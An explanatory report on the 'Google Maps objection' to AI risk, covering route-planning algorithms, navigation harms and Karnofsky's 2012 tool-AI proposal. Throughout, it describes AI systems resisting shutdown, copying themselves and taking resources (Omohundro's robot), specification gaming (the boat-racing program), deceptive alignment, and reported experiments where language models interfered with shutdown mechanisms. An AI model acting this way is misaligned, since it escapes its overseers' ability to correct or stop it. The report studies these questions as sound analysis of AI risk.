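# Is superintelligent AI dangerous only if it is badly designed? The Google Maps objection and the behaviour of narrow optimisers

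## The objection and the terms it uses

The Google Maps objection is that superintelligent AI, meaning AI that far outperforms people at almost every intellectual task, would be dangerous only if somebody built it badly. Google Maps finds better routes than any human navigator could, yet it never proposes clearing the road by force, even though an empty road would shorten the trip. Its engineers did not need a list of forbidden proposals to prevent this. People who raise the objection conclude that being very good at reaching a goal does not make a system reckless. Critics reply that a route planner behaves well because there is so much it cannot consider, and that general intelligence removes those limits.

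Both sides are talking about optimisers, which are systems that search a set of options for the one that scores best on some measure, called the objective. For a route planner, the options are routes and the objective is, roughly, a short travel time. In *If We Succeed*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022) uses the term "standard model" of AI for this arrangement, in which people set the objective and the machine works out how to achieve it. His examples include GPS route-finding and Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. These are narrow optimisers, because their options and their model of the world cover one limited domain. A general planner can look for ways to achieve its objective in any domain, including by influencing people and computers. Most of the dispute is about how much of what is true of narrow optimisers is also true of general planners.

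### The worry

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that a system with a harmless goal can still do harm. His standard example is a chess-playing robot. The robot can't play chess when it is off, so an action that keeps it running scores better than one that lets somebody unplug it. In a conference talk of March 2008, which he later posted as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro added that such a robot would try to copy itself onto other machines and steal resources. Staying switched on is an instrumental goal, something a system seeks because it helps with almost any other goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, generalised the idea into the "instrumental convergence" thesis, that sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones. He discussed five: survival,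 keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming smarter, better technology and more resources. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the argument to a much wider audience.

Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, described a simpler way for things to go wrong. When a system optimises over n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and people may care a great deal about one of those variables. Suppose a program sets the speed of a delivery van and its objective counts only travel time. Speed also affects fuel use and the danger to pedestrians, but the objective leaves these out, so the program will increase either by any amount to save a second. It will set the speed to the highest the van can reach. The danger to pedestrians is a side effect, a change in the world that the objective does not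 count. Russell needed the hedge "often". *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* notes that the claim is not immediately obvious, but considers it likely where the objective pushes some variable to a maximum or minimum, as it does with the van.

Some philosophers think the case for instrumental goals is weaker than it looks. J. Dmitri Gallow examined Bostrom's argument in 2024. According to Salib and Goldstein (2025), in *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky*, Gallow found "grains of truth" in it but thought it vastly overstated to call catastrophe the default outcome. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* rejects one item on Bostrom's list, the claim that a rational agent will tend to preserve its goals. Neither criticism affects Russell's point about the van, which does not depend on instrumental goals.

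### Two claims inside one objection

People who cite Google Maps usually have two claims in mind and slide from one to the other. The default claim is that optimisers with a well-chosen structure avoid wild side effects without anyone having to forbid them. An unsigned blog post from a research project at Utrecht University, Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), contains the most explicit argument for it. Set out in steps, and extended to superintelligence, it goes like this:

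1. An objective ranks only the options in the search space that the designers defined.
2. More computing power improves the search through that space and adds nothing to the space.
3. Theft, coercion and resistance to shutdown lie outside the search space of a well-structured optimiser, so it cannot select them.
4. A superintelligent system could do its work inside a search space of this kind. (*Critics attack this premise.*)
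5. Therefore a well-structured superintelligence would not select such actions, and it would need no list of prohibitions.

The first three premises are hard to fault when applied to a chess program. The Utrecht author thinks it impossible by definition for the program to step outside the game, because its goal has no meaning there. But the author concedes that a chess program whose options extended beyond the game would find the tactics Omohundro describes. The post compares this to teaching chess to a military drone that can already identify and kill combatants, after which nobody should be surprised when it kills its opponent. Given that concession, the argument depends almost entirely on premise 4.

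Premise 4 has some support. The Utrecht author doubts that a "most general" search space is a manageable idea, since it would have to be infinite along so many dimensions. Katja Grace (2022) makes what seems a better argument in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*: a system can reliably achieve a result without searching for new ways to do it. Grace imagines a robot that keeps a house tidy using a huge number of if-then reflexes and never comes up with a strange new method. If full maximisers are hard to use without causing damage, buyers have a reason to prefer machines like this.

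But people want generality for its own sake. Russell estimates that raising everyone on Earth to a respectable rich-country living standard would be worth $13.5 quadrillion in present value. He expects general-purpose AI to make this possible because the same systems could design bridges, improve crops and teach children to read. A system with that job probably could not have a search space as tidy as a road map. Grace also grants that goal-directed systems are attractive because they take over the high-level strategy that a person would otherwise have to supply. Premise 4 is therefore a prediction about what people will choose to build, and the good behaviour of route planners is little evidence for or against it.

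Even if premise 4 were true, the argument would rule out only harmful *means*, such as theft, and not the side effects of options inside the search space. The van's top speed was an ordinary option in that space.

The design claim is about engineers. It holds that a dangerous superintelligence would need a design no competent engineer would choose:

1. A superintelligence would do catastrophic harm only if it had some gross fault, such as an objective with no time limit, resistance to being switched off, or a habit of reading instructions over-literally.
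2. Engineers know how to build systems without those faults.
3. A competent team would catch any fault that slipped through before the system had the power to do great harm. (*Critics attack this premise.*)
4. Therefore only an incompetent design would be dangerous.

The AI scientist Yann LeCun's version compares such a machine to a car with a 1,000-horsepower engine and no brakes. Muehlhauser (2016) reproduces it in order to answer it in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*. The philosopher Maarten Boudry spells out premise 2 in Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't*. He argues that goals should be conditional and temporary, so that an AI pursues them only while it is running and always subject to further instructions. Boudry points out that no chess engine resists being unplugged one move before mate, and that it would be foolish to design an AI that fights its own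 maintainers.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the best support for premise 3 in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They imagine a robot whose owner tells it to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it took the order literally, it might ignore traffic laws or attempt theft, and its owner would shut it down and redesign it. They argue that organisations give a system consequential work only after it has done well at lesser tasks, so an over-literal machine would fail long before anybody trusted it with anything important.

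Critics have two replies. Russell's is that disaster does not take a gross fault. It takes only a highly competent machine and people who cannot state their preferences completely and correctly, and even competent engineers cannot do that. The other reply is deceptive alignment, where a system behaves well under evaluation and harmfully once it has gained power, so early tests would not reveal the problem. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception, but they regard it as an engineering problem in which defenders have the advantage because they can examine the system's internals. They may be right, but this changes the claim. If catching the fault depends on inspection methods that researchers are still working out, a team could be competent by every ordinary standard and still miss it. Indifference to shutdown cannot be assumed either. In reply to Boudry,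 a reader of the Human Progress newsletter cited experiments in which some language models interfered with a shutdown mechanism against explicit instructions. Boudry attributed this to role-play that varies with the wording.

One can accept the default claim and reject the design claim. The Utrecht post, for instance, contains no argument that engineers will avoid widening a search space. A skilled team might widen it on purpose, because customers pay for what the wider system can do.

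### One formula and four limits

A single formula describes what an optimiser does:

$$a^{*} = \underset{a \in A}{\arg\max}\; U(M(a))$$

Here *A* is the option set, everything the optimiser can consider doing or recommending. *M* is the world model, the optimiser's internal description of what each option *a* would lead to. *U* is the objective, which turns the described outcome into a number, and *a\** is the option with the highest number. Suppose a route planner has three routes in *A*, and *M* predicts 42, 38 and 55 minutes for them. If *U* is minus the number of minutes, the planner compares the routes only on travel time and returns the 38-minute one.

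A limit on harm can be part of *A*, *M* or *U*, or it can lie outside the formula, with whoever acts on *a\**. For each of the nine cases that follow, this report identifies which of these four limits held and which was missing.

A chess app on a phone is limited by its **option set**, *A*, which contains only the legal moves in the current position, usually a few dozen. No chess move unlocks a door or sends an email. A stronger search makes the app better at choosing among these moves but does not add new ones.

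Predictive text on a phone keyboard is limited by its **world model**. Its option set is enormous and includes sentences that could frighten or defraud somebody. But *M* describes only which words tend to follow which. It has no information about readers, so the program cannot pick a sentence for its effect on them. This is a weaker protection than a small option set, because the program might still produce a harmful sentence by accident. In systems that learn, *M* can also grow without anybody deciding that it should.

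The limit people notice first in a home heating controller is in its **objective**. *U* measures how close the room is to 20 degrees, so once the room is there, nothing is left to gain. But a modest target like this doesn't make every machine safe. Grace describes a spectrum of systems that all have the same target, keeping one room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. It begins with a thermostat, goes on to one that also works the windows, and ends with a system that buys research and builds a mining empire. Bostrom makes a similar point about an agent with the goal of making 32 paperclips. After making them, it could still use extra resources to check and recheck the count, as long as checking didn't take away from anything else it valued.

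The reason is uncertainty, as *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* shows with a simple calculation. Suppose the objective is to bring a variable *v* to 15, with a penalty equal to the squared error. The average penalty is then the squared distance between 15 and the mean of *v*, plus the variance of *v*. A system that already hits 15 on average can still improve its score by reducing the variance, and one way to do that is to take control of whatever makes *v* fluctuate. Time limits seem to help more. Grace observes that someone who cares mostly about winning their current timed chess game has no reason to spend the game's limited time gathering resources.

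Designers can also rarely measure what they want, so they use a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in. Narayanan and Kapoor recall a boat-racing program whose proxy was points. It learned to circle one area indefinitely, hitting the same targets, and never went on to the finish line. This is an example of specification gaming, which means scoring well on the stated objective in a way its designers did not intend. The usual fix is a safeguard term, a part added to the objective to penalise unwanted behaviour. For example, Boudry suggests that any resistance to shutdown should set an AI's reward to zero.

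The remaining limit is **who acts on the result**. A flight-comparison site finds the cheapest fare, and a person decides whether to buy a ticket with a nine-hour wait in the middle of the night. The site is a tool because it only reports its best option. A program that carried out its best option, by booking the ticket itself, would be an agent. Holden Karnofsky's 2012 proposal for a general AI modelled on Google Maps relied on this limit. The limit is only as good as the person's willingness to check the result and ability to recognise a bad option.

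The four limits help explain how Omohundro and the Utrecht author could reach opposite conclusions about chess machines. Omohundro defines an intelligent system as one that takes actions *in the world* to accomplish its goal. His robot can do anything a robot can do, its world model includes the off switch, its objective covers all the chess it will ever play, and it acts for itself. The Utrecht author's program can only make legal moves, models only the board, tries to win one game, and is used by a person who can close the window. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) complained that his nine-year-old nephew followed the argument easily while adults stood up in his lectures, red in the face, to reject it. The nephew was right about the robot, but some of the adults may have been thinking of something like the program.

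## Google Maps: how it chooses a route and what harm it does

The route planner in Google Maps is much more like the Utrecht author's chess program than Omohundro's robot. It works on a graph, which is a set of points joined by links. In the simplest version, each point is a junction and each link, or edge, is a stretch of road. Every edge has a weight, such as the number of minutes it takes to drive. A route is a chain of edges, and the planner has to find the one from the start to the destination with the lowest total weight.

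### Searching the graph

Comparing every route is hopeless because the number of routes grows explosively with the number of junctions. In 1959 the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra published a method that gets the same answer with far less work. It spreads out from the start, and at each step it settles the shortest route to the nearest junction it has not settled yet.

Suppose a map has five junctions: home (H), work (W), and A, B and D. The road from H to A takes 4 minutes, H to B takes 2, H to D takes 5, A to B takes 1, A to W takes 5, and D to W takes 9. All the roads are two-way.

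| Step | Junction settled | Minutes from home | New or better times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | H | 0 | A in 4, B in 2, D in 5 |
| 2 | B | 2 | A in 3 instead of 4 |
| 3 | A | 3 | W in 8 |
| 4 | D | 5 | none (W by way of D would take 14) |
| 5 | W | 8 | search ends |

Settling a junction makes its time final, which is safe because no road takes less than zero minutes. When the algorithm settles B at 2 minutes, any other route to B would start by going to A or D, which are both more than 2 minutes away. The algorithm recovers the route by looking up which neighbour each junction's best time came from. W's time came from A, A's from B, and B's from H, so the fastest route is H–B–A–W, at 8 minutes. The more obvious route, straight from H to A and on to W, takes 9 minutes.

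Step 4 was wasted effort, because D lies in the wrong direction. A* (pronounced "A star"), which Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael published in 1968, avoids much of this waste. For each junction, it adds the time from home to an estimate of the time still to go, and it examines the junction with the lowest total next. The estimate must never be too high. A suitable one is the time needed to drive in a straight line to W at the highest speed any road allows. Suppose this is 5 minutes from B, 4 from A and 8 from D. After A* has examined H, the totals are 7 for B (2 + 5), 8 for A (4 + 4) and 13 for D (5 + 8). It examines B first, which cuts the time to A to 3 minutes and A's total to 7. It then examines A and reaches W with a total of 8. That is now the lowest total, so the search ends with the same route as before. A* never follows the roads out of D, because no route through D could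 take less than 13 minutes.

Suppose a house stands between B and W, and driving through it from B to W would take one minute, cutting the whole trip from 8 minutes to 3. Neither algorithm generates this route, even to reject it, because both only add up the travel times of edges on a list, and the list has no edge from B to W. Nor could either generate a plan to clear the road by force, since that isn't a movement from one junction to another.

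*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes and colleagues, 2023), a paper by Google researchers, describes the same thing in terms of rewards, which are costs with the sign reversed. Two points with no edge between them have a reward of minus infinity. This is the default for every pair of points that the mapmakers have not joined, and nobody wrote it as a rule against driving through houses. A road map lists what is allowed, and that list is much shorter than a list of everything a driver shouldn't do.

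Even so, people wrote many rules into the map, one road at a time, including one-way streets and banned turns. *The Traffic Concentration Effects of Urban Navigation Services* (Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2024) notes that navigation services in Italy also take account of the zones where cities restrict traffic. The Google Maps objection is right that no engineer had to forbid driving through houses, but the planner's routes follow traffic law because people put those rules in the map.

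### Costs copied from drivers

The example scored routes by travel time, but people often don't take the fastest route. In a global test by Barnes and colleagues, the route with the shortest predicted time exactly matched the driver's actual route in 38.9% of trips. Adding hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads raised this to 42.8%. These penalties are very mild safeguard terms that someone had to write.

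The researchers then tried to learn the costs from drivers instead. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and searches for behaviour that earns a lot of it. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behaviour and works out what reward would explain it. The procedure has four steps:

1. Start with the costs from the version with hand-tuned penalties.
2. Take a trip that somebody really made, and work out how the current costs would send a driver between the same two points.
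3. Make the roads that the driver used cheaper, and the roads that only the planner used more expensive.
4. Repeat with other trips until the planner's routes are as close to the drivers' routes as they will get.

In the classic form of the method, the direction in which to change the parameters θ is

$$\sum_{s,a}\big(\rho_{\text{driver}}(s,a)-\rho_{\theta}(s,a)\big)\,\nabla_\theta\, r_\theta(s,a)$$

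Here *s* is a stretch of road, *a* is a turn onto the next one, and *r* is the reward for making that turn. The two ρ terms give how often the driver and the planner make that turn. When they match for every turn, the sum is zero and learning stops.

Step 2 takes the most computing. It runs quickly if drivers are assumed always to take the best route, but this works badly because real drivers are erratic. Assuming instead that they choose at random, with better routes more likely, works well but takes far more computing. The new algorithm used this slower method for the first few turns and Dijkstra's algorithm for the rest of the route. Using the slower method for ten turns gave the most accurate routes, and training was 70% faster than when it was used for the whole route. The researchers suggest that people may also plan this way, weighing the next few turns carefully and approximating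 the rest.

The graph had about 200 million road segments. The data covered two weeks, with 110 million trips for training and 10 million for testing. A typical car trip was 9.7 kilometres long and crossed about 100 segments. The largest model had 360 million parameters because it gave every edge in the graph its own adjustable reward. These individual rewards improved the results more than the choice of learning algorithm did. In tests on nine metropolitan areas, the new algorithm matched 46.3% of car trips without them and 50.3% with them. It beat the best older algorithm by less than half a per cent.

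The final model matched 49.6% of car trips worldwide, a 15.9% improvement on the version with hand-tuned penalties. For mopeds and scooters, which the researchers could test only in the nine areas, the improvement was 24.1%. The paper's abstract reports these two figures as a "16–24% improvement in route quality", where "quality" means an exact match with the route the driver took. The figures don't measure whether the new routes are safer or better for anybody outside the car. The trips also came from people who had navigation switched on, so the model probably copied some of Google's own earlier advice.

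A model that copies drivers picks up preferences that nobody wrote down as rules. Barnes and colleagues mention hills, safety and scenery among the things drivers trade off without saying so. These preferences are partly local, since a model trained on one region did worse in others. Drivers also know where the map is wrong. In Nottingham, the map listed a useful road as private property because it had a gate, although the gate was never closed. The planner sent people on a long, narrow detour until the model learned from drivers that the road was usable. In Spokane, the model learned that a row of flexible posts blocked a road the map showed as open.

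A learned cost does not show why drivers avoid a street. Many different sets of costs explain the same trips equally well, as the researchers note, so a high cost may mean that drivers feel unsafe there or that the street has speed bumps. The costs also reflect only drivers' preferences. Someone who wants fewer cars under her bedroom window contributes nothing to the data unless drivers avoid her street for their own reasons. If the owner of the Nottingham road had wanted people to keep out, and enough drivers had ignored this, the same procedure would have treated the road as acceptable.

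Some of the planner's good behaviour therefore comes from people who were already behaving well. This supports the objection a little, because it shows an optimiser picking up preferences that nobody wrote down. But Google had 110 million examples of people doing exactly this task, and the worst a badly learned cost can do is favour a bad road. The learning gave the planner no new options. It sets a cost for every road segment in advance, and an ordinary graph search uses those costs to answer each request.

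The paper also gives a small example of why designers dislike a narrow option set. The researchers considered having the model choose among the five or so routes that Google Maps offers for a trip, which would have been far easier to compute. They decided against it because the route the driver wanted was often not among the five.

### Wrong maps and uncounted costs

On a rainy night in September 2022, Philip Paxson drove off a bridge in Hickory, North Carolina, and died. Part of the bridge had collapsed in 2013 and nothing blocked the road. His widow sued Google in 2023, alleging that Google Maps had directed him over the bridge and that a local resident had reported the collapse to the company in 2020. In November 2024, three men died in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh when their car fell from an unfinished bridge, and police suspected that a navigation app had led them onto it.

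The error in these cases is the opposite of the one people imagine with the house. If the allegations are right, the map included an edge that didn't exist in the world. The search worked properly, because the bridge was the best way across given that edge, and a more powerful search would have picked it too. The only remaining limit was the driver, who can't check a bridge in the dark. These deaths were caused by errors in the map, and the remedy is to correct it faster. Google already collects many corrections. Daniel (2026), in *How we’re reimagining Maps with Gemini*, puts drivers' reports of crashes, roadworks and the like at more than 10 million a day. That makes the allegation about the 2020 report more troubling, because it suggests that Google can receive information and still not change the map.

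Other harms happen even when the map is accurate. In January 2018 Leonia, a small New Jersey town near the George Washington Bridge, closed about sixty streets to non-residents during rush hours because navigation apps were sending commuters through them. Traffic researchers use the term "cut-through traffic" for cars that pass through a neighbourhood without starting or ending their trip there. Cornacchia and colleagues cite earlier studies in which navigation moved traffic from highways to local streets, parks and tourist destinations.

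If a residential street saves a commuter two minutes, the objective scores that route as two minutes better. The noise and the danger to a child on a bicycle are side effects in exactly the same sense as in Russell's van example. Large numbers of cars make the problem much worse, since nobody in Leonia would have minded one extra car. But better coordination would not necessarily solve it. A single controller that directed every car only to minimise total driving time might well send *more* traffic down quiet streets, because they have room to spare. The fault is that the objective omits the harm to people on those streets. Planners can add that harm to the objective, or a town can do what Leonia did and remove its streets from the routes available.

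### Many drivers at once

Some harm remains even when the map is correct and the objective includes everything the drivers care about. The standard example goes back to the English economist Arthur Pigou in 1920. Two roads connect two towns. The first always takes an hour. The second is shorter but gets congested, and takes *x* hours when a share *x* of the drivers use it, so it takes half an hour if half of them do.

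A planner that serves one driver at a time will always recommend the second road, since it can never take more than an hour and usually takes less. So everyone uses it, *x* is 1, and everyone spends an hour. The average time for any split is

$$(1-x)\cdot 1 + x\cdot x$$

This is lowest when *x* is one half, at 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 hours. An even split would save a quarter of all the time on the road. Planning each driver's route individually doesn't produce this split, because each driver who joins the second road slows down everyone already there, and that delay isn't counted in the joining driver's own travel time. Economists and computer scientists call this selfish routing. The ratio between the selfish result and the best one, here 1 to 0.75 or 4/3, is called the price of anarchy.

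It's hard to persuade drivers to accept the better outcome. In the even split, half of them spend an hour on the slow road while the other half arrive in thirty minutes. An app that assigned people to the slow road for the common good would lose them to an app that didn't. Cornacchia and colleagues give a related reason for assuming that navigation services optimise for the individual: the services can't force drivers to comply or predict who will. Even a very competent company can therefore keep producing the worse result, because each customer wants the fastest route.

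In 1968 the German mathematician Dietrich Braess found that adding a road can make everybody's trip slower. Suppose two routes connect the same towns. Each has one road that takes *x* hours, where *x* is the fraction of drivers using it, and one that always takes an hour, but the order is reversed on the second route. Drivers split evenly, and each spends 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 hours. Now suppose an instant link is built between the midpoints, so that a driver can take both *x* roads and skip the fixed ones. Any single driver gains by switching, because the trip would take only 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 hour. But once everybody has switched, each *x* road takes a full hour and the trip takes 2. Nobody can save time by going back, because an *x* road plus a fixed road now also takes 2 hours.

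An app can have a similar effect without anyone building a road, because telling drivers about a road they didn't know is much like adding one. *Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks* (Toso, Frasca and Kibangou, 2023) surveys such results and describes a case in which total travel time was longest when every driver had complete information about the available routes.

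Their model shows how large the effect might be. It has two routes, both with a speed of 50 kilometres an hour. The short route is 0.875 kilometres long and can carry 900 vehicles an hour, while the long one is 1.35 kilometres and can carry 1,800. Out of habit, a third of drivers without the app take the short route and two thirds take the long one. App users choose a route based on current travel times.

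With 1,500 drivers an hour, the app is almost entirely beneficial. If its users always follow its advice, the model's equations give an average trip of about 7.0 minutes when nobody has the app and about 6.3 minutes, the best possible average, when 27.5% of drivers have it. If more drivers have it, too many take the short route, as in Pigou's example, but the loss is less than 0.1%.

With 2,100 drivers an hour, the app can cause a queue even though the two routes together could carry 2,700. About 693 drivers take the short route out of habit, which leaves room for 207 more. The short route is full once about 15% of all drivers use the app. The app keeps recommending it because the drive along it is still quicker, so a queue forms at the entrance. In the model, when adoption is high, about 1,285 drivers an hour head for the short route, which can take only 900, so the queue grows indefinitely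 while the long route runs less than half full.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that the app's travel time covers the road but not the queue in front of it. A real app that measured speeds on the approach road would pick up at least some of the delay. Toso and colleagues also ran the case in a commercial simulator that moves individual vehicles. The short route filled up and a queue formed again, but it levelled off. The result is still a useful example of two faults combining, because many users act at once and the app's world model leaves out the place where the damage appears.

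Cornacchia and colleagues simulated the morning peak on the real street plans of Florence, Milan and Rome, using GPS records to estimate where people were going. Google Maps, Bing Maps, Mapbox and three settings of TomTom supplied the routes. They raised the share of drivers who followed a service from 0 to 100% in steps of ten points and repeated each simulation ten times. The other drivers took the fastest route with random errors, to imitate people who know the city only roughly. They defined route diversity as the number of road segments that at least one car used.

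| City | Route diversity at full adoption | Share of CO₂ emitted on main roads, from no adoption to full | CO₂ per vehicle in heavy traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florence | 11.8–14.3% lower | 17.6% to 36.3% | lowest at 70–80% adoption |
| Milan | 3.8–6.9% lower | 9.9% to 26.4% | 19–22% lower at full adoption with Google Maps and TomTom |
| Rome | 9.7–14.3% lower | 26.0% to 33.7% | lowest at 40% adoption with Google Maps, later 2.2% *above* the level with no app |

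In this simulation, moderate use of Google Maps cut emissions even in Rome, and universal use cut them by about a fifth in Milan. The harm appeared when many drivers received similar advice on roads that were already busy. Bing Maps did worst in Rome, with emissions 9.1% above the level without an app. TomTom's eco-routing, which counts fuel as well as time, followed the same general pattern. Counting fuel in each driver's route was not enough to prevent the harm, because it came from the combined effect of all the routes.

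To check that the result was not specific to Italian cities, the researchers repeated the experiment on an artificial grid. When all the cars shared one origin and one destination, routes became less varied but emissions kept falling. When two streams of traffic crossed in the middle, the reductions levelled off, as they had in the cities, because drivers concentrated on the same roads got in each other's way.

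Traffic in the table moved towards main roads, which may seem to contradict what happened in Leonia. Part of the explanation is probably how the simulated drivers behave without an app. In the Italian study they make random errors that scatter them over small streets, so an app moves them back to larger roads. In the two-route model most of them stick to the big road out of habit, so an app moves some of them off it. The Italian study also used each service's routes for typical traffic, to exclude the effects of accidents and roadworks. An app responding to a live jam on the highway is much more likely to send people through a neighbourhood. The study is therefore weak evidence that cut-through traffic is rare.

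None of these harms is a catastrophe, and some are small compared with the time and fuel that the planner saves. But sending a thousand cars lawfully down the same street is a side effect of ordinary options, like the van's top speed, and limiting the planner to those options did not prevent it.

### Gemini in Google Maps

By late 2026 the app contains much more than a route planner. Google has connected it to Gemini, its family of general-purpose AI models. In March 2026, Daniel announced the launch of Ask Maps, which answers questions such as where to charge a phone without a long wait for coffee. Gemini models also analyse street-level and aerial photographs to build the three-dimensional view that drivers see. Schenck (2026) reports in *Now even CarPlay users can talk to Gemini during Google Maps navigation* that, since October, drivers with Apple's in-car system have been able to ask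 Gemini for another route or a place to refuel.

Some newer functions act on the world. Gemini can text a friend for a cyclist who is running late (Google, 2026, *Gemini in navigation is now available for walking and cycling*). In August, Ask Maps began to take food orders. It finds a restaurant on the way home and puts the dish in the cart, and the user reviews and completes the order (Daniel, 2026, *Ask Maps gets more helpful with food ordering and more*). The November update (Khorasani, 2026, *New Ask Maps features to help with holiday travel and prep*) went further by letting Ask Maps phone a business or book online to arrange a haircut or a car repair for users in the United States (Steele, 2026, *Google Maps expands Ask Maps with itineraries, list search, and appointment booking*).

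The planner that Karnofsky took as his model in 2012 did none of this. In the terms of the first section, the app is now partly an agent, and its option set includes messages and phone calls to people. Two of the four limits still partly apply: appointment booking covers only beauty, pet care, and car and home repairs, and a person has the final say in food ordering. But no list contains everything a caller might say, so good behaviour on the phone has to come from something other than a short list of options. Google's choice to attach a general model to the best-known example of a useful, bounded optimiser is also evidence on premise 4 of the default argument, the claim that a superintelligent system could do its work inside a bounded search space.

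The route search has probably stayed separate from the language model. The clearest evidence comes from the products that Google sells to other developers. Google's *Powering the next era of agentic experiences* describes AI answers that draw on "the Google Maps routing engine" for directions and live travel times. Google's *Maps Experience agent tools*, a guide for programmers, describes how a language model that needs a route calls a tool named compute_routes with an origin and a destination, and gets back a distance and a duration. Google is unlikely to have built its own Ask Maps in a completely different way, though neither document covers the app.

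If the app works like this, Gemini can choose a strange destination or ask for too many stops, but it can't make the route engine return a road through a living room. Gemini can still describe the result wrongly. Google warns developers that a model's final answer may not include the exact information the tool returned, and tells them to check it.

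## The 2012 proposal for a general AI that works like Google Maps

Google Maps became the standard example in this debate after Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a long critique of the Singularity Institute in May 2012 as part of an argument about where to give money. The institute was a small non-profit that studied the risks of superintelligent AI and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In one part of the critique, which a reader reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, Karnofsky complained that the institute had neglected the difference between tools and agents. Its staff were working on "Friendliness", a theory of how to give an AI agent goals that are good for people. Karnofsky thought a general AI could be a tool, like Google Maps, and that nobody would need such a theory before building one.

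### Scoring an action without carrying it out

As Karnofsky understood it, Google Maps scores several routes and displays the best one. If he dislikes the route, he can change the settings or ignore the advice. The program gains nothing from his agreement, so it has no reason to trick him. He described tools and agents in general with two short lists of instructions:

| | Tool | Agent |
|---|---|---|
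| Step 1 | Using the data D, find the action A that gives the highest value of P | Using the data D, find the action A that gives the highest value of P |
| Step 2 | Show a person A, its likely intermediate results, and other actions that score well | Carry out A |

If programmers can write step 1 as a separate part, they can add an instruction to display the result and never write one to execute it. Karnofsky believed that nearly all existing software allowed this. Even Watson, the IBM program that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could list its best answers with their scores. He also suspected, without much confidence, that any intelligent system must consider and score actions before it performs one.

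People at the institute had discussed "oracle AI", which only answers questions, but they usually pictured it as an agent locked in a box. Karnofsky's tool would have no goals that needed containing. It might misunderstand a question and rank the wrong answer first, but it wouldn't try to mislead anyone. He also noted that Omohundro defines an AI as something that acts in the world, which assumes the point in dispute.

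One of the replies Karnofsky had already heard was that general AI would come from a program rewriting its own code, and that this process would inevitably produce an agent. He doubted both claims. A tool could take part in self-improvement that stopped after a set number of rounds and left a better tool. A program clever enough to improve itself like this would also probably already be very useful as a tool.

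Others told Karnofsky that scoring options well requires data, and that collecting data is a kind of action. He answered that a tool takes its data as fixed. If more data would help, it can report what it would collect and why, and leave the decision to a person. Programmers could later drop the human review for kinds of request that experience had shown to be harmless.

Karnofsky had also heard that teams racing for power would build agents no matter what anyone recommended. He replied that programmers that reckless wouldn't use a theory of Friendliness either, so the remedy was security against such people. This is a fair criticism of the institute, but it doesn't defend the tool proposal, which protects the world only if everyone able to build an agent chooses not to.

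### The pseudocode

Karnofsky had sketched his tool as a program a year earlier, in a phone call and emails with Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype. Dario Amodei, now chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, joined the call. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) published the exchange as *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*. The table below gives the program without the dollar signs that marked its variables. Suppose a health official asks the program for the cheapest way to halve malaria in a district.

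| Line | What it does |
|---|---|
| `utility_function = construct_utility_function(process_user_input());` | Turns the official's request into a rule for scoring outcomes. Karnofsky assumed that this part would understand requests as well as a person does. |
| `foreach action in all_possible_actions {` | Takes the possible actions one at a time: mosquito nets, a vaccine, draining a marsh, and everything else. |
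| `action_outcome = prediction_function(action, data);` | Predicts the outcome of the action from a fixed body of data, larger than any person could read. |
| `utility = utility_function(action_outcome);` | Scores the predicted outcome on malaria cases and cost. |
| `if (utility > leading_utility) { leading_utility = utility; leading_action = action; }` | Remembers this action if it beats the best one so far. |
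| `}` | Goes back for the next action until none is left. |
| `report(leading_action);` | Shows the official the winning action, divided into parts, with predictions for different times and conditions. |

This program expresses the formula from the first section. The list of all possible actions is *A*, the prediction function is *M*, and the utility function is *U*. No line of the program carries out an action.

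The code also shows how little Karnofsky's tool has in common with a route planner. A route planner can't propose clearing the road because its options and world model are limited. Karnofsky's tool searches every possible action with a model of everything, so the only safeguard it still has is the person who reads the answer.

Tallinn made much the same complaint. He worried mainly about the prediction function, which he called a rug with all the potential problems swept under it. He asked what would guarantee that a program given an extremely hard mathematical question wouldn't cause harmful side effects, such as taking over more computers, while looking for the answer. Karnofsky saw no danger there. He said that people imagine the result of an action without performing it, and that a computer could do the same with a formula.

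Tallinn also argued that either the proposed AI was safe because it fell well below human level at something important, such as predicting people, or it only *seemed* safe because Karnofsky was picturing it in a narrow domain. Karnofsky rejected the first possibility because he wanted a fully general system, but he never fully answered the second.

Tallinn and Karnofsky agreed on more than the later public argument suggests. Tallinn pointed out that a trivial "master" program could turn the tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and then doing it. In his example, the program asks which data to send over the internet to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere. Karnofsky granted that adding such a program would probably be easy. He also called the tool "enormously dangerous", because it would help its user get anything the user wanted, including control of the world, but he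 thought it would be safe with a well-meaning user who accepted checks from other people. He considered connecting Google Maps to a car so that it did the driving "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person", though self-driving taxis now do something very similar.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, answered the critique in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012). He argued that an instruction such as "make suggestions, don't do anything" sounds safe only because it is in English, and that problems arise when someone tries to express it in mathematics. Karnofsky's code names four parts without explaining how any of them works: understanding what the user wants, predicting what actions would lead to, searching for a good plan, and explaining the plan to the user.

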